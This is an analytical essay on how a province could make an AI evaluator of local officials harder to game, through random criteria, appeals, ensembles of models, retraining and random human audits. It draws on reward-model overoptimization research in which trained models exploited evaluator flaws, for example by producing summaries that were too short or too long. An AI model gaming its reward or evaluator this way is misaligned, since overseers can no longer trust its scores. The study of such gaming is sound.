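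China's checks mainly let the central government see what its subordinates are doing. They could give an AI evaluator accurate data on every county's air without subjecting the leaders' own standard to any scrutiny. Even for air quality, central monitoring seems to work better when the public is also watching. In Yang and colleagues' data, officials' tendency to concentrate their cleaning around the monitors was strongest in provinces where residents were least involved in environmental matters.

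## Ways to make an AI evaluator harder to please

Independent evidence limits what officials can fake. A province can also design the assessment so that officials gain less from pleasing the evaluator, for example by randomising the criteria, adding more models or having people check some of the verdicts. Each design works against some kinds of gaming and has its own drawbacks. The evidence on these designs comes mostly from theory and machine learning.

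### Secret criteria and random draws

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of a subject their examination would cover, because they would have to learn all of it. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood proposed something similar in 2004 for England's National Health Service, where organisations were gaming a published list of performance indicators. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) recounts both proposals and works out when such opacity helps.

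In the model, an official has two tasks and finds one easier. The principal wants a balance of both but doesn't know which one he finds easier. If she publishes fixed weights, he will usually spend all his effort on whichever task earns him more for the effort. Letting him choose between several published schemes doesn't solve this. A scheme that pays extra for one task, such as maintenance, to tempt officials who find it harder is even more attractive to officials who find it easier, and they will then do nothing else.

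Now suppose the principal announces that she will toss a coin after the work is done and reward only the task it picks. An official who has worked on one task alone has an even chance of getting nothing, so a cautious official does some of both. In this simple version of the model,

effort on the easier task − effort on the harder task = log λ / (rβ)

Here λ is how many times more tiring the harder task is, r is how much the official dislikes risk, and β is the reward per unit of effort on the task that the coin picks. With λ = 1.5 and β = 2, the results are:

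| Dislike of risk (r) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The formula applies only while the official does some of both tasks, and in the first row he does not. An official who hardly minds risk treats the coin toss as a half-sized reward for each task, so he does only the easier one.

Published weights are better in other cases too. If the province already knows that Lin prefers new connections to maintenance, it can pay more for maintenance. If uneven work does little harm, preventing it isn't worth making officials bear extra risk. People want compensation for that risk, and a province that offers none may lose good candidates.

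The effect of uncertainty depends on what the official believes. With the coin toss, she knows that both tasks have an equal chance of counting. If she is sure that growth will count and unsure about everything else, uncertainty pushes her towards growth, as when Lin built a pumping station instead of fixing leaks in the earlier example. A province that wants balanced effort should therefore publish the list of criteria and the odds, and keep only the draw secret. It could list twelve areas of Lin's work and draw four at the end of the year for close examination. Ederer and colleagues find that rewarding a random subset of many tasks balances effort much as the coin toss does, and requires less monitoring. The masked scheme for Chinese graduates used similar logic, but drew the evaluator instead of the tasks. A fixed secret list is weaker, because officials can buy it or work it out from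 each other's grades.

However, the model does not include officials polishing their files. A well-written file looks good whichever criteria the province draws, while maintenance helps an official's evaluation only if it is among them. Random criteria could therefore make polishing more attractive to a cautious official. To avoid this, the province could use the draw to decide which results to check against outside evidence.

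### When officials play safe

Under a holistic verdict, officials may not know what good work is, as they would if a coin toss chose between known tasks. An official who can't tell what the evaluator rewards may decide to do as little as possible.

Suppose Lin could rebuild the town's oldest water mains, which would mean cutting off the water for several weeks. She has a 70 per cent chance of success. Success would be worth 10 million yuan to the county, and failure would cost it 5 million. The average result is a gain of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 million yuan, so the province should want her to try.

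Lin gains a point under a clear metric for every million yuan the county gains and loses one for every million it loses. She expects the same number of points on average under an opaque judgment, but can't predict how the AI will judge the project. It might praise a success lavishly or overlook it, and it might treat a failure as reckless or as bad luck. An uneventful year earns 0 points under both systems. Lin dislikes uncertainty, so she values a gamble at its average minus a twentieth of its variance.

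| | Clear metric | Opaque judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Success (70 per cent) | +10 | +20 or 0, equally likely |
| Failure (30 per cent) | −5 | −10 or 0, equally likely |
| Average points | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Variance | 47 | 125 |
| Value to Lin | 3.1 | −0.7 |

Under the clear metric, she rebuilds the mains. Under the opaque judgment, she leaves them alone, although the average reward is the same.

This happens only because doing nothing is safe. If the AI reliably took 3 points off for an idle year, inaction would be worth −3 to her and she would rebuild the mains. But the evaluator would have to distinguish an idle year from one in which nothing needed doing.

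A clear metric can also prevent useful reforms. If the province counted only the days without water, Lin would lose points even if she succeeded, but an AI that read the whole file might understand why the water was off. The metric in the example works well because it measures the right thing, which real metrics often don't.

The province could make its AI evaluator more predictable by publishing past cases with their verdicts, including honest failures it did not penalize. But officials would also learn from those cases what the evaluator rates highly. The example's numbers are invented, and only an experiment could show how many officials would react as Lin does.

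### Verdicts that officials can't contest

Suppose the AI marks Lin down for the rise in complaints and gives no reasons. She won't know to mention the old cases she reopened. She gets an unfair grade, and the province misses a correction that could have improved its evaluator. Secret criteria also make it easier for the people who run the system to punish someone they dislike and blame the model.

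Explaining every verdict lets officials compare the explanations and learn what to write next year. Random draws reduce this problem because the province can publish last year's draw and the evidence behind each grade without revealing next year's draw. If the province used a fixed secret list instead, the same explanations would gradually reveal it.

An appeal also has to involve more than reading the model's explanation, which may not reflect the real reason for the grade. A person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict could assess the evidence again, including anything the official has added. That takes time, and if most of the officials who narrowly miss the top grade appeal, the province may lose much of the saving that made AI attractive.

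### Several models instead of one

Using several models might offset one model's bias toward tidy prose. Researchers first tested this idea on reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built five reward models from the same base model, varying only the random settings. They mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement between people, then used the five models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or subtracting points when the models disagreed prevented it. Under reinforcement learning, these two more cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but stopping it completely also required a small penalty on changes in the behaviour of the model being trained.

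In that experiment, a larger model stood in for people. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. They trained five base models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. Groups of reward models with different base models resisted gaming better than groups that shared one, and both did better than a single reward model. But all the members of a group shared some errors, which combining their scores couldn't fix. Models trained against these groups wrote summaries that were too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality. Chatbots trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts.

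More recent studies have tested whether models from different companies are more independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the gold standard. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the number of judges, n, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

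effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models like them could never raise that above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single model 71.8 per cent. On a second set of sentences, the best model clearly beat the panel, by 84.2 to 77.7 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 examples in the first set, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

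*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern on legal questions. For 98.4 per cent of them, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

Better models may not be more independent of one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If errors in scoring officials' files were similarly correlated, averaging the scores of three such models would reduce the typical error by 16 per cent, compared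 with 42 per cent for three independent judges. A panel that combined leading models with smaller, weaker ones was more independent, but the three leading models were still more accurate as a group on this test (93.3 against 91.5 per cent).

Models share errors partly because developers train them on much of the same text and with similar methods. If human raters prefer confident prose, every model that learns from their ratings can pick up the preference. Eisenstein and colleagues' results also suggest that a shared base model makes errors more alike, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. A shared developer or base model can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between leading models from different companies as between three from Google. They could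 not identify the cause.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a province can't detect errors its models share by looking only at their scores. Suppose three models give Lin's file 7, 7 and 8. Those scores may be right, or all three models may be adding 2 points for tidy prose. Disagreement reveals only the errors that the models don't share, so the province needs an outside check to find the rest. That check can be wrong too, so Afrin and Shihab recommend two that work in different ways. For Lin, these might be a laboratory test and an inspector's visit.

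A panel of models would still help against an official who practises on only one of them, since some of the tricks she finds won't work on the others. It would help less if she could practise on all of them. Giving each model different records might make their judgments more independent than buying models from different companies would, because a flattering report couldn't affect the judgment of a model that was given only the water tests.

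The cautious rules also harm honest officials. If each of five models wrongly marks down 5 per cent of good files, and their mistakes are independent, taking the lowest score will wrongly mark down 23 per cent of good files (1 − 0.95⁵). That figure would be smaller if the models shared errors, but the panel would then be less useful.

### Changing the evaluator

Regularly retraining the evaluator protects mainly against the worst outcomes. When Wolf and colleagues optimized a language model heavily against their first evaluator, the model's gold score fell below zero. After four rounds of retraining the evaluator, the gold score stayed positive under equally heavy optimization. But in every round, the evaluator's scores diverged from the gold standard again once the model's answers differed enough from those in the evaluator's training data. A province would therefore have to keep updating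 its evaluator for as long as officials kept adapting. Averaging the scores of old and new evaluators was not significantly better than using the newest alone, at least with small evaluators.

Each change makes grades harder to compare across years. Suppose Lin's score rises from 6.1 to 6.8 in the year that the province switches models. The province could have both models grade the same 200 old files to find out how much of the rise is real. If the new model scores them 0.5 higher on average, the switch would account for 0.5 of Lin's rise, leaving 0.2. But the difference between the models may be larger for some files than for others. If it is larger for short reports and Lin writes short ones, the remaining 0.2 could also come from the switch.

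With a new evaluator every year, a good official could also miss the rewards for three "excellent" grades in a row because one evaluator disliked her style. But an official who gets the top grade from three different evaluators is less likely to have succeeded by pleasing just one of them.

Frequent changes also discourage long projects. If new mains take four years to build and Lin expects the criteria to change after two, she has reason to choose a project that will earn credit now. The province could reduce this problem by keeping its published criteria fixed and changing only the model that applies them.

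### Random audits by people

The province could also pick some officials at random each year and send inspectors to examine their work closely, however the AI rated them. Surprise matters because people can behave well until the inspectors leave, as did the factories that released wastewater in the rain.

In the earlier example, a false claim about new pipes stopped being worthwhile for Lin once the chance of discovery exceeded 2 per cent. If inspectors audit 5 per cent of officials and uncover half of the false claims they look into, the chance is 2.5 per cent, just enough to deter her. In a province with 5,000 officials, that means 250 audits. If each takes two inspectors ten working days, the province needs about 23 full-time inspectors, which it could probably afford.

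Random audits do much less to deter polishing, since it is legal and carries no heavy penalty. At worst, inspectors will replace Lin's flattering grade with an accurate one, and 95 per cent of the time nobody will visit. But the audits also show how far the AI's verdicts differ from what inspectors find on the ground, which the province can use to correct the evaluator. If inspectors find that the AI overrated 20 per cent of the 250 officials, the true share in the province is probably between 15 and 25 per cent. A rise from one year to the next would suggest that officials are learning to please the evaluator.

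The sample has to be random for this to work. If inspectors visit only officials the AI flags as suspect, they will never meet those who have fooled it. Inspectors should also reach their own verdict before seeing the AI's, or they may just agree with it.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a model judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can at most halve the number of trusted human labels that an accurate evaluation requires. The proof concerns AI systems, but if something similar holds for officials who know their work better than the evaluator does, a province can't expect a handful of audits to be enough.

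Human inspectors can be captured too, as happened with the firms that ran China's pollution monitors. The province could also draw the inspectors by lot and bring some in from elsewhere, though outsiders would need longer to understand a county.

### Using the AI to choose whom to investigate

Another option is to use the AI's verdict only to decide where to send inspectors, not to determine pay or promotion. Hefei's tender system and Zhejiang's anti-corruption alerts already work roughly like this, for narrower purposes.

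An AI evaluator can still help inspectors choose whom to visit after officials have learned to game it. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 officials are hiding a serious problem and inspectors can make 250 visits a year. Random visits would find about 25 of them. If the AI flags 250 officials and is right about half, inspectors will find 125. If officials then learn to look innocent and the AI is right about only a fifth, inspectors will still find 50, twice as many as with random visits. The province could also send inspectors to 200 officials flagged by the AI and 50 drawn at random. The random visits would give a rough idea of what the AI misses.

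Officials would still have a reason to game this evaluator, but they would aim to look ordinary instead of excellent. That could discourage unusual projects such as rebuilding the mains, unless the inspectors have a reputation for fairness. An investigation can damage a career even if it finds nothing, so the province would have to keep what the AI flags confidential. If the party committee still decides promotions using growth figures and its own impressions, officials will continue to game those.

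### How much should depend on the verdict

Higher stakes make officials work harder, but also try harder to please the evaluator. Suppose each point of the AI's verdict is worth s to Lin. She can raise the verdict by doing real work, worth 1 per unit to the province, or by polishing her file, worth nothing to the province. Both raise the verdict equally and take the same effort, so she does s units of each. With the same effort costs as in the earlier examples, the surplus is s − s².

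| Stakes (s) | Real work | Polishing | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Raising the stakes from 0.25 to 0.5 helps a little. Raising them again to 1 doubles the amount of real work, but the burden of the extra effort cancels out the gain.

In this example, lower stakes reduce work and polishing in the same proportion. They could reduce polishing more than work if officials first have to learn how to please the evaluator. If learning this takes Lin 60 hours, she will do it when a better grade is worth 100 hours to her, but not when it is worth 40. The stakes can also differ between parts of the assessment. The province could let outside water tests count heavily towards Lin's promotion, and use the AI's reading of her reports only to decide whether to send an inspector.
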